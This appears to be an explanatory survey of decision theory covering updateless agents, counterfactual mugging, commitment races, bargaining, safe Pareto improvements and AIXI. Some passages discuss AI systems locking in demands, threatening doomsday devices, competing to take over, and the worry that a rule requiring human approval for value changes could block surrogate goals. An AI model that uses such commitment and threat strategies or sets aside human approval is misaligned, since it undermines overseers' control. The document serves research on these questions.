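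Where the rule does impose a constraint, the constraint can be wrong. Suppose the filmgoer decides that the film has a one in four chance of being a drama, and that any drama would be French. She multiplies her old probabilities by 3/4, so German falls from 2/3 to 1/2. French falls from 1/3 to 1/4, but adding the 1/4 for dramas brings it to 1/2. The two languages are now equally likely, which seems reasonable but violates the rule. Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth replaces the old set of possibilities with a new one and can change how old propositions relate to each other, so there is no general way to tell which beliefs the discovery leaves unchanged.

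Pettigrew reports a counterexample by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. A guest hears someone singing in the shower of a shared flat. He assigns probability 1/2 to the singer being the landlord and 1/2 to the singer being Bob, the only tenant he has thought of, so he also assigns 1/2 to the singer being a tenant. Then he realises that there may be another tenant. If he preserves the ratios between these probabilities, "Bob" and "a tenant" must each remain as likely as "the landlord", and so as likely as each other. The other tenant then has probability zero, which is absurd.

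Defenders have tried to repair the rule. Roussos (2024) argues in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that Mahtani's cases show the need for an account of how awareness itself changes before anyone can say how to extend probabilities to the new possibilities. Schipper proposes a version for agents that are not fully confident in their priors, in which the agent gives weights to several priors and uses the one with the greatest weight. Even a small doubt about a prior can lead such an agent to abandon it after a discovery. Suppose the favoured prior has a weight of 3/4 and another has 1/4, and the agent then sees four equally plausible ways to extend the favoured prior but only one way to extend the other. Each extension of the favoured prior has a weight of 3/16, so the agent switches to the extension of the other prior, which still has 1/4.

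Pettigrew is more permissive. He thinks people should reason from their priors only as long as they still see the world through them. Discovering a new possibility often ends this, in many cases because they realise they would have started with different probabilities had they known of it. They may then choose new priors, for instance by imagining what they would have assigned at the outset and updating on all their evidence. An open-minded agent revises its priors in the same way but does not update them on the evidence.

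Pettigrew holds that rationality constrains the result only loosely. Two reasonable agents in Alice's position could therefore revise *p*(*C*) to 0.05 and 0.2, and one would dare while the other swerved. An opponent who knows only that Alice is open-minded can't tell which she will do.

This uncertainty might give an open-minded agent a reason to close its mind. *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists three possible motives. Open-mindedness may take too much computation, the agent may expect to acquire beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse, or others may respond better to a closed mind. For example, a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate and so work better as a commitment. An agent with the third motive is again in a commitment race.

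### Demski's case for eventually learning

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) argues for a broader kind of open-mindedness, in which an agent may eventually revise its prior in response to ordinary facts as well as new possibilities. It opens with a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega tosses one coin, it lands tails, and Omega asks for $100 every week from then on. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails.

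A UDT agent that pays once will pay every week, because by its prior each week of paying is worth $4,950, just like the original bet, and nothing it learns changes that figure. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 because of a coin that it knew all along had landed tails. Demski expected many readers to start feeling foolish at some point, especially if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin. Several commenters had no objection to paying, and one noted that the case resembles a single mugging with a recurring fee. Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition.

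He thought another example made the point better. Suppose an agent's prior gives equal probability to living on Earth and living in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updating agent would. The agent finds itself on Earth, and Omega asks for $100. Paying would add $4,950 to its expected winnings on Earth but lose the lizards' reward, so it refuses if that reward is worth more than $4,950. It will keep refusing however long it lives on Earth. If Lizard World had a prior probability of only one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion would have the same effect.

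UDT keeps the lizards in its calculation whatever it sees, whereas an updating agent would soon have dismissed them. When decision theorists say that UDT pays Omega, they assume that the agent's prior contains the problem as described and nothing that interferes with it. A real agent would need a broad prior to learn what problem it faces, and such a prior is likely to contain many worlds as strange as the lizards'. A commenter objected that worlds that punish updating might balance those that reward it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem but did not expect everything to cancel out.

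He therefore considered a condition called Eventual Learning. Let *P*ₙ be the agent's prior after it has updated on its first *n* observations. At time *t*, the agent applies UDT with the prior *P*_f(t), where *f*(*t*) lags behind *t* but grows without limit. Suppose it makes one observation a week and *f*(*t*) is *t*/10, rounded down. If it sees the coin in week 1, it updates on the result in week 10. It pays Omega nine times, $900 in total, and then stops, which secures nine of the possible rewards in the heads-world. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent pays each time, because it has not yet updated on the latest toss.

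Demski used this condition to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn, although the usual applications of UDT assume that the agent has learned. He did not claim that every rational agent must satisfy the condition. An alternative is to keep UDT but give the agent a prior in which no possible world can go on influencing decisions in another forever. It is an open problem whether a prior can meet this restriction and still be rich enough to learn from.

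### Bargaining between possible worlds

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested to Demski that an agent might treat its hypotheses as parties to a bargain instead of adding up their expected utilities. He illustrated this with an agent that has $500 and will meet Omega five times, all for the same coin. Nash bargaining, with zero as the outcome if talks fail, maximizes the product of the agent's final wealth in the two worlds:

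| Times the agent pays | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice, while ordinary UDT would pay all five times and leave nothing in the tails-world. Bargaining might also limit the lizards' influence, because they demand a great deal from other worlds. But Demski called the idea hand-wavy. In a single counterfactual mugging, paying only makes the tails-world worse off, so bargaining would not lead to payment unless it were part of a larger deal.

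### Which prior to trust

An imaginary critic in Demski's post argues that UDT departs from what looks best after an observation only when it has good reason to, and that an agent that updates will regret doing so and want to make itself updateless. Demski replied that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would want to stay as it is. He and colleagues have since given a simple proof for UDT1.1, assuming that an agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. They found the result unsatisfying because a UDT1.1 agent chooses its whole policy at once, so it never has to trust a decision it will make later. The proof also takes for granted the agent's prior, which is what Demski had questioned.

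Demski's main reply was that a reason according to the prior is not always a good reason. Suppose people could build a UDT agent with exactly their own values and only had to choose its prior. They would want to give it their own prior, but they don't know precisely what that is. If they had narrowed it down to two candidates, they would want the agent to find out which was right and use it, rather than compromise between the two forever. He thinks people are in the same position as this agent, because they are still working out which prior they endorse.

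A commenter answered that ordinary UDT can already learn such things, since its policy can make its actions depend on what it finds out. Demski agreed that this often works. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that only rainbows or only puppies are valuable, and will later learn which. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies are. Waiting to learn which to make is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50, so the agent waits.

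But suppose each hypothesis also places full value on what the agent would do in the world where the other is true. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if rainbows are valuable and nothing otherwise, an average of 100. Making whichever turns out to be valuable is still worth only 95. The agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are the valuable ones. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours and doubts that an agent can exclude them from a broad prior without learning.

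Another commenter thought Demski still hoped to get the benefits of both revising the prior and keeping it. The commenter argued that an agent that revises its prior loses the strategic benefit of keeping it, and can't tell in advance which revisions are safe, because others may punish even a change in the beliefs it endorses. Demski answered that an agent can pay Omega some of the time, and so keep part of the benefit without sacrificing too much in the world it is actually in. The commenter replied that the agent must still either update or not in each decision.

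## How to limit the damage when commitments conflict

Even an open-minded agent may meet another whose commitments conflict with its own. In the bargaining example, Alice claimed 10 under the Nash solution, Bob claimed 6.67 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and both got nothing. Several proposals aim to reduce the losses from such a clash without having either agent give in to every demand. An agent has to adopt them early, because it can't do so once it has bound itself to refuse all compromise.

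### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky described one approach in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Two agents that can read each other's source code play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating throughout gives them 12 each, and defecting throughout 8 each. Suppose the second agent insists on defecting once while the first always cooperates. The first then gets 9 and the second 14. The first agent does better than the 8 it would get if both always defected, but if others can foresee that it accepts such terms, they will never offer it anything better.

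Yudkowsky would refuse this bargain. But if the second agent sincerely thinks that 11 for the first and 13 for itself would be fair, he would accept a bargain that gives the first agent 10 and the second 11. The second agent then gets less than the 12 it would have got from the bargain Yudkowsky considers fair, so it gains nothing from its different view. His rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Each agent can prepare a list of concessions, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), in which every step leaves the other side worse off too. The two agents then settle where their lists meet.

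If no suitable bargain lies in between, an agent can get the same effect by randomizing whether it accepts. Shlomi, a LessWrong commenter, gives an example in which a fair trade would earn each trader $10, but one of them offers a deal worth $15 to himself and $4 to the other. If the other accepts with a probability just below 2/3, the proposer expects slightly less than $10, so he would have done better to offer the fair trade.

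Alice and Bob can apply the rule like this:

| Proposal | Chance that the other accepts | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob proposes 6.67 for each | just under 0.75 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Alice proposes 10 for herself and 5 for Bob | just under 0.67 | about 6.67 | about 3.33 |

Alice thinks 5 is fair for Bob, so she accepts his proposal just often enough to leave him with slightly less than 5 on average. Bob treats her proposal the same way. Either proposal is worth more to both than a deadlock, though both would do better still if they always accepted one of the two.

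The rejections can be rarer when a breakdown is more destructive. If each of them lost 100 in a breakdown, Alice would need to reject Bob's proposal only about 1.6 per cent of the time to bring his expected payoff down to 5. Her expected payoff would also be about 5, but she would now face a small chance of losing 100.

As with daring against a committed opponent, Alice's rejections deter Bob only if he considers her policy before he makes his demand. Otherwise they only lower her average from 6.67 to 5. Even if he does consider it, he has a reason to make the demand if some people always give in. If one person in ten accepts whatever Bob proposes, the rest would have to lower their chance of accepting from Alice's 0.75 to 0.72 to remove his incentive. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself in the comments, noting that the penalty for unfairness must be steep enough to outweigh what a few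 exploitable agents give away.

Alice also needs to know what each bargain is worth to Bob. If he could persuade her that his own proposal was worth only 5 to him, she would accept it every time. She must consider his alternatives too, because a smaller trade on unfair terms doesn't penalize him if he can make the same trade again with someone else. The rule also assumes that she already has an idea of fairness. Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" solution to that problem and asked only what an agent should do once it had one. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes the rule in a similar way, by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

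Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful variant, in which each agent receives the share that the other considers fair for it. Alice would get 6.67 and Bob would get 5, with no risk of deadlock. But neither agent's payoff would then depend on how much it allowed the other, and a commenter objected that an agent could therefore lower the other's share out of spite, or threaten to, without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent that did this would lower its own payoff, and even a small loss would be enough to deter an agent that is merely spiteful.

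### Keeping commitments revocable for a while

Some clashes happen because agents learn of each other's commitments too late. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. If each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in their demands before either notices the conflict.

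A protocol called Boomerang would give agents time to notice that their commitments conflict. Agents register their commitments with a shared authority, such as a blockchain network or an international body, which records the time of each one. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent submits its decision to keep or revoke the commitment, in a coded form that others can't read yet but can check later. The agent whose commitment would become binding second may make its decision depend on the first agent's.

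Suppose that in a game of Chicken, a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 10, the one who swerves gets −20, and each gets −100 if they crash. The fixed period is one minute. Alice registers a commitment to dare after one second, and Bob registers the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. Without the protocol, they would crash. With it, Bob can submit the decision "revoke if Alice keeps hers". Alice keeps hers, so Bob swerves, and Alice gets 10 while Bob gets −20.

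Bob has good reason to make his decision conditional. If Alice revokes, he gets 10 either way. If she doesn't, he gets −20 with a conditional decision and −100 with an unconditional one. Because his decision is sealed, he can't use an unconditional one to frighten her. Alice should keep her commitment unless she thinks Bob is more than about 27 per cent likely to dare regardless.

A further rule lets both drivers improve on this result. Bob can register a new offer under which both drivers stop, he declares Alice the braver driver, and he pays her 1. He also permits her to make her earlier commitment depend on whether he keeps this promise. If she accepts, she gets 11 instead of 10, and he gets −1 instead of −20.

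The protocol still leaves a race to register first. In this example, Alice gained 30 more than Bob by registering a second earlier. The protocol also needs extra rules to prevent other races. If agents could end the waiting period early, they would race to do that. If they could reveal a sealed decision early, they would race to frighten each other with it, so the protocol lets anyone who learns a decision in advance cancel the commitment. Even sealing a decision quickly suggests that the agent does not mean to revoke, so the authority may have to forbid sealing in the first part of the period. Offers made just before a deadline can also turn into ultimatums.

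The hardest problem is getting agents to use the protocol, since it restrains only those that commit through the shared authority. An agent might announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted third party to seal exactly that decision, or dare unconditionally to build a reputation for ruthlessness. If Alice can predict Bob's program, sealing his decision hides nothing from her, so he again has a reason to be the kind of agent that never revokes a commitment. The protocol also can't help agents that can't communicate.

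### Fighting a less harmful war

Two countries that can't agree on who should give way might still agree to make their conflict less destructive. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, developed this idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission. A commission can demand the desert by sending an army (DM) or only its leader (DL), or it can refrain while keeping an army for defence (RM) or without one (RL). If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, whatever either of them demands. Otherwise the payoffs, with Aliceland's first, are these:

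| | Both demand | Only Aliceland demands | Only Bobbesia demands | Neither demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have armies | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Neither has an army | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army than without one, whatever the other country does. The commissions will therefore choose between DM and RM, and if both choose DM, the countries fight a war and get −3 each. The parliaments can't tell how likely a war is, because they don't know how the commissions will decide who should yield.

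They can instead instruct both commissions to leave the army out and choose between DL and RL, while treating a double demand as if it were worth −3 to each country. The commissions then face the same numbers as in the choice between DM and RM:

| | Bobbesia: DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland: DL | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| RL | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A commission that would have demanded the desert with an army should now demand it with only a leader, and one that would have refrained should still refrain. If only one side demands the desert, that side gets it, as before. But if both demand it, there is no war, and each country's actual payoff is 1.

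Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement: each side is certain to do at least as well as without it. The guarantee holds if the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and if removing such options doesn't affect how they play. They must also play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The parliaments don't need to know how likely war was without the change. If each commission would have sent its army with probability 1/4, as in the game's one symmetric equilibrium, the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

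The instructions must bind both commissions, and each country's instructions must apply only if the other country gives matching ones. If Aliceland alone left its army out, it would get −5. The commissions must also act as if they would still lose 3 when both demand the desert. A commission that used the true payoffs would always demand it, since 1 is better than 0 and 2 is better than 1, and an opponent that still feared a loss of 3 would yield. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for improvements that require less verification, using promises such as disarmament that the other side can see broken by watching the game.

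### Why each side might agree

The parliaments in this story don't estimate probabilities. An updateless agent does, and it might reject a safe Pareto improvement for fear that others would then bargain harder. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked when such agents would accept one. In their setting, each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting.

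In their example, two AI assistants choose a time for their employers to meet. If both choose slot 1, the first employer gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, both employers get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its employer's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield, in which case the meeting never takes place.

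A renegotiation program avoids this by adding a second stage to an ordinary program. It first checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If so, it works out what the two ordinary programs would do. If the result is wasteful, it proposes a replacement that is at least as good for both sides, and carries out that replacement if the other program proposes the same one. In all other cases, it acts as the ordinary program would. If both assistants propose slot 3 after a clash, each employer gets 1 instead of 0.

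Adding this stage leaves a player no worse off if the other program doesn't renegotiate or proposes a different replacement, as long as that program treats a renegotiator no more harshly than it would have treated the ordinary program. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the players are certain this condition holds. They argue that a program has no evident reason to punish an opponent for being willing to renegotiate when that willingness has made no difference to it.

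The players may still disagree about the replacement, which recreates the original bargaining problem. In a more elaborate version, each program therefore announces a list of outcomes it would accept, and the two choose from the outcomes on both lists. A program's list may depend on the other program. An agreement is efficient if neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Each player can safely add outcomes that give the other side no more than its worst payoff from any efficient agreement, because the other side then gets no more from a conflict than it could have had by giving in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions about punishment, players can do this without lowering their own expected payoff, and that if both do it, each gets at least its own worst payoff from an efficient agreement.

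In Chicken with the payoffs used earlier, a driver who swerves while the other dares gets −1, so with this guarantee, two drivers who would have crashed and lost 10 each now lose at most 1 each. The guarantee helps Alice much less in her dispute with Bob. The efficient agreements there run from (0, 10) to (10, 5), so Bob is guaranteed at least 5 but Alice only 0. The proof also doesn't cover players who commit one after the other or have private information about their payoffs.

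DiGiovanni has since pointed out that the published program offers its fallback even to opponents that negotiate very aggressively, so they have little to lose by making larger demands. He expects that making the offer conditional will solve this problem, but the fix still needs a formal check.

### How a cheaper conflict can change demands

A reliable fallback can make agents more aggressive from the start. If two drivers know that they will lose only 1 in a crash, daring is never worse than swerving, and each has reason to dare. A driver who relies on the fallback and then meets someone without it may suffer the full loss from a crash. DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

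He considers two conditions that could limit it. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that always demands 60 per cent satisfies the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent without the prospect of a fallback. Researchers haven't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

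Another kind of safe Pareto improvement, a surrogate goal, gives threats a less harmful target. Suppose the blackmail victim from the earlier example could make herself care slightly more about a worthless painting than about her secret. A blackmailer would then do better to threaten the painting. If the blackmailer carried out the threat, the victim would lose nothing she originally valued. For this to work, the victim must give in to the new threat as readily as she would have to the old one, and the blackmailer must be able to tell that she will. The victim may also need to adopt the surrogate goal before making any bargaining commitments, because a victim with nothing at stake could demand too much.

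Safe Pareto improvements do not resolve the underlying disagreement. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are deciding which values to build into a superintelligent successor. One demands a 50 per cent share, and the other demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then compete to take over without using the device, which is better for both than the doomsday outcome.

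The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published DiGiovanni's agenda, expects advanced AI systems to use such methods by default, but fears that early systems or their developers might rule them out by accident. For instance, a company might forbid its system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, no one could approve a surrogate goal. The agenda therefore includes tests of whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and research into when each side would agree to an improvement.

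### Rewarding others for being openly fair

An agent's decision rule is a strategic choice if others can read it. Alice can choose a rule under which Bob does best by openly committing to a fair policy, rather than always swerving for him, which would reward his stubbornness.

Under such a rule, Alice's program would first look for a joint policy that both sides consider fair, such as a coin toss to decide who dares. If the two programs can verify that they agree on one, they follow it. If they can't, Alice's program gets her the highest payoff it can while keeping Bob's expected payoff slightly below what she considers fair. The closer Bob's policy is to what she considers fair, the more he gets. The earlier suggestion that Alice should sometimes dare against a committed opponent is a simple case of this rule, and Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers works in much the same way.

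If Bob adopts a rule of this kind with a different idea of fairness, the damage can be fairly small. Suppose Alice thinks a fair coin toss should decide who dares, which is worth −0.5 to each, and Bob thinks he should dare 70 per cent of the time, which is worth −0.7 to Alice and −0.3 to him. Alice limits Bob to about −0.5, and Bob limits Alice to about −0.7. If they could use a shared lottery to coordinate, they could reach those payoffs by crashing about once in 95 encounters.

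Bob must be able to read Alice's rule before he settles on his own, and must be willing to respond to it. If he reasons as Alice does, he has a motive to choose his rule first and let her respond, so the race may move from actions to decision rules. Martín Soto accepts that choosing a decision rule is strategic, but doubts that this choice removes the conflict between bargaining power and responsiveness. The approach is supposed to produce an agent that never regrets learning anything. According to Soto, only complete updatelessness could ensure that, which would make the agent dependent on its prior again.

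### Committing before looking at the other side

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, argues that there is much less pressure to hurry than the theory of commitment races implies. Another agent's commitments can't influence an artificial superintelligence (ASI) until the ASI simulates that agent accurately enough to discover them. The ASI should therefore take its time to think carefully, commit to a fair demand and to resisting threats, and only then examine the other agent.

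Two agents that do this may still make incompatible demands, so their commitments also have to ensure that a small conflict causes only a small loss. Suppose each demands 51 per cent of a pie. Each commits to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49 per cent, plus a further 0.5 per cent of the pie from the other's share for every 1 per cent by which its own share falls short of 51 per cent. If *x* is the percentage each finally keeps, then *x* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *x*), so *x* = 47. Together they lose 6 per cent of the pie because their demands overlapped by 2 per cent.

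The second penalty discourages bluffing. Without it, an agent could demand 70 per cent, hoping to meet one that asks for only 30. Against an opponent that demands 51, it would still keep 49, so it would lose nothing by trying. If both agents use the full rule, the one that demands 70 per cent gets 28 and its opponent gets 9. The same rule causes heavy losses when disagreements are larger. Two agents that each demand 60 per cent keep 20 per cent each, and two that each demand two thirds get nothing. The proposal relies on superintelligent agents guessing each other's demands closely enough to avoid such losses.

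Its author soon became less confident, and in a note dated 13 April put the chance that it works at 75 per cent. The worry was that an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side accurately, and so expose itself to the other side's threats.

Three days later, the author described a more serious flaw. Under the proposal, an agent refuses to yield even to a "rock", an opponent that has made itself unable to change its demand. But the agent could make an exception for rocks that committed themselves before they knew about the exception. This looks like an improvement, because yielding to them avoids a damaging fight and can't encourage anyone to become a rock, since the exception covers only those who didn't know they would benefit. If everyone adopts it, though, the agents that do best are those that bound themselves to a large demand without thinking about how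 others would respond. This again rewards committing in ignorance, so the race may return.

A commenter had argued that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock. Refusal can deter that decision only if the prospect of it influenced whoever made the decision, even if they could not simulate the agent that refuses. The author at first thought this impossible, but then allowed that a complex agent might reason partly by simple methods that a simpler agent could anticipate. The author still thought the scheme for dividing the pie could stop a small overlap between demands from turning into a disaster, but no longer claimed that refusing to simulate the other side was enough to solve the problem.

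## Where AIXI and the updateless rule agree and where they part

Whoever wrote each example so far gave the updateless agent a prior over two or three possible worlds. An agent in an unfamiliar world needs a far broader prior. AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could produce. Hutter offered it as a mathematical definition of an intelligent agent, and no computer could carry out its calculations in full.

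AIXI updates by discarding environments that conflict with what it has observed, but an updateless agent with the same prior would choose the same actions. The two rules lead to different actions only in environments that depend on what the agent would have done after observations it never received, and AIXI's prior contains no such environments.

### How AIXI chooses its actions

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, divides the agent's life into cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards. A history is the list of all actions and percepts up to a given cycle, and a policy assigns an action to every history. As Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019), each action is a function of the history so far, and each percept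 is a function of that history and the latest action.

An environment is a program that reads the agent's actions one at a time and returns a percept after each. Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes. Each machine writes on the tape the other reads, and each has a private work tape the other can't read. The environment therefore has no information about the agent except the agent's past actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, repeat a common comparison of the agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons and doesn't believe the game is simulating him.

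AIXI gives each program it might face a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits. This weighting favors simple explanations, and Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964 for predicting sequences. If a computer is fed random bits from a fair coin, 2⁻ⁿ is the chance that the first *n* bits spell out one particular program of that length. A universal prior is any prior that gives every environment of this kind a positive weight, and a universal mixture is the average of all the environments, weighted by such a prior.

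To choose an action, AIXI works backward from the end of a fixed lifetime of *m* cycles. For every history that could precede the last cycle, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It uses these results to choose for the cycle before, and so on back to the present. The calculation alternates between taking a maximum over the agent's actions and taking an average over the percepts that might follow. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes the action that gives the first maximum in this expression:

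max Σ max Σ … max Σ (*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × *ξ*(*e* ‖ *a*)

Each "max" ranges over the actions in one cycle and each Σ over the percepts. The *r* terms are the rewards from now on, and *ξ*(*e* ‖ *a*) is the probability the universal mixture gives to the percepts *e* if the agent takes the actions *a*.

Suppose an agent presses a left or right button in each of two cycles. Its prior contains only two programs. Program A is 3 bits long and returns a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. Program B is 4 bits long and does the reverse. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/16, so A is twice as likely as B. The first press reveals which program is running, so the agent can always earn 1 with the second press.

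| First press | Total reward under A | Total reward under B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |

The agent presses left, then presses left again if it got a reward and right if it did not. AIXI does the same with every program in its prior. That makes it incomputable, so Hutter described a limited version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time.

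### Why updating makes no difference to AIXI

The value of a policy is its average total reward over all complete histories, each weighted by its probability. Wyeth and Hutter write that probability as a product of two factors:

probability of a history = *π*(*a* ‖ *e*) × *ξ*(*e* ‖ *a*)

The factor *π*(*a* ‖ *e*) depends only on the policy. For a deterministic policy, it is 1 if the policy would take every action in the history at the point where it occurs, and 0 otherwise. The factor *ξ*(*e* ‖ *a*) depends only on the environment, because an environment returns the same percepts for the same actions regardless of the rest of the policy.

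Now suppose the agent has lived through a partial history *g* and has to decide what to do next.

1. Some complete histories begin with *g* and the others don't.
2. What the policy does after *g* affects only the histories that begin with *g*. The others contribute the same amount to the policy's value whatever the agent does now.
3. The policy with the highest value by the prior must therefore do as well as possible on the histories that begin with *g*.
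4. An agent that updates on *g* sets the probability of the other histories to zero and divides the probabilities of the remaining ones by the same number, the prior probability of what it has seen. Dividing every term by the same number doesn't change which course of action comes out best.

The updating agent and the updateless agent therefore do the same thing. In the toy example, suppose the agent presses left and gets no reward. The prior assigns histories that begin this way a total probability of 1/3, all from program B, so pressing right next adds 1/3 to the policy's value and pressing left adds nothing. After updating, the agent is certain of B, so pressing right is worth 1 and pressing left is worth 0. It presses right in both cases. Because the choice is the same, Hutter leaves the division out of AIXI's formula. He also notes that, for a fixed lifetime, choosing one policy at the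 start and replanning in every cycle lead to the same actions.

Dai had already observed that an updateless agent can ignore worlds in which nothing depends on how it would respond to its present input. In AIXI's setting, every environment that conflicts with the history is such a world. The setting also provides the function Dai left unspecified, *M*, which gives the probability of each history if the agent implements a certain policy. To compute *M*, one runs each environment program with the actions the policy chooses, without having to ask what would be true if a mathematical fact were different.

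The equivalence holds only along histories that the policy can reach. The agent in the toy example presses left first, so its plan for what to do after pressing right does not affect the policy's value. All plans for that case are therefore equally good under the prior, whereas an agent that replanned after pressing right would still choose sensibly. Game theorists require subgame perfection to address the same gap, and Alice's threat to retaliate against Bob relied on this gap. It is harmless for AIXI because no environment can respond to a part of the policy that AIXI never carries out.

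*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) points out that the lifetime also has to be fixed. An agent that always looks the same number of cycles ahead can change its mind. Suppose it counts only the rewards of the present cycle and the next, and in cycle 2 it can either take a reward of 1 at once or wait for a reward of 5 in cycle 3. In cycle 1 it plans to take the 1, because cycle 3 is too far away to count, but in cycle 2 it decides to wait. An updateless agent that kept to the standard of cycle 1 would take the 1. The two agents disagree about which rewards count, and they would disagree even if neither observed anything.

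### Environments that depend on the policy

An environment is policy-dependent if its percepts depend on what the agent would do after observations it never receives. In such an environment, the probability of a history is no longer the product of a factor for the policy and a factor for the environment, and the second step of the derivation fails. What the policy does after *g* can affect the value of histories that do not begin with *g*, so an agent that considers only histories beginning with *g* may overlook the most important effect of its choice.

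Counterfactual mugging is such a case. The agent can receive the $10,000 only after heads, but whether it does depends on the action its policy assigns to tails. No program in AIXI's prior can represent this dependence. After heads, Omega never asks for money, so the environment program never reads an action that shows whether the agent would have paid. The prior contains programs that pay $10,000 after heads and programs that pay nothing, but it can't contain one that pays only if the agent would have handed over $100 after tails.

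Suppose AIXI believes that the coin is fair and that $10,000 will arrive after heads with probability *q*. By its prior, paying is worth 5,000*q* − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000*q*. Refusing is better by $50 for any *q*, just as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem was better by $1,000 for any *q* under causal decision theory. AIXI therefore refuses when the coin lands tails and Omega asks for the money.

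AIXI would have rejected a policy of paying even before the toss, so updating does not explain its refusal. An updateless agent with AIXI's prior would also refuse, because no environment in that prior rewards a readiness to pay. Before the toss, AIXI might still sign a contract that obliged it to pay. Signing is an action, which an environment program can read whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the prior contains programs in which Omega rewards people who have signed.

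AIXI can also handle a predictor that bases its predictions on past behaviour. Suppose Omega tosses a fair coin every week. After tails it asks the agent for $100, and after heads it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent paid the last time the coin landed tails. The coin lands heads once, on average, between one tails and the next, so each $100 payment has an expected return of $10,000. An environment program can follow this rule because the rule depends only on actions the agent has already taken. Once AIXI has learned the rule, it pays until too little of its lifetime remains for paying to be worthwhile.

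Newcomb's problem lies between these cases. The agent does choose between one box and two, and it finds out what is in the opaque box only afterwards. A program could therefore return $1,000,000 whenever the agent takes one box and $1,000 whenever it takes both. Another program could fill the opaque box at random, regardless of the choice. Everitt and colleagues argue that a model of this type can't properly formalize the problem, because it requires a probability for each percept given each action, and it isn't clear which probabilities are right, since evidential and causal decision theory would supply different ones. If AIXI met the same predictor many times, it would favour the programs that had predicted its rewards best and come to take one box. In a single encounter, its choice depends on which programs have the most weight.

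A similar limitation affects more practical learning methods. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates how much reward each action brings and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. They proved that in environments that respond to the program's policy, this method can settle only on ratifiable policies. A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. Paying Omega is not ratifiable, because an agent with a policy of paying has already secured the reward after heads and would do better to keep the $100 after tails. Such a learner could therefore meet Omega any number of times without settling on the policy that earns the most.

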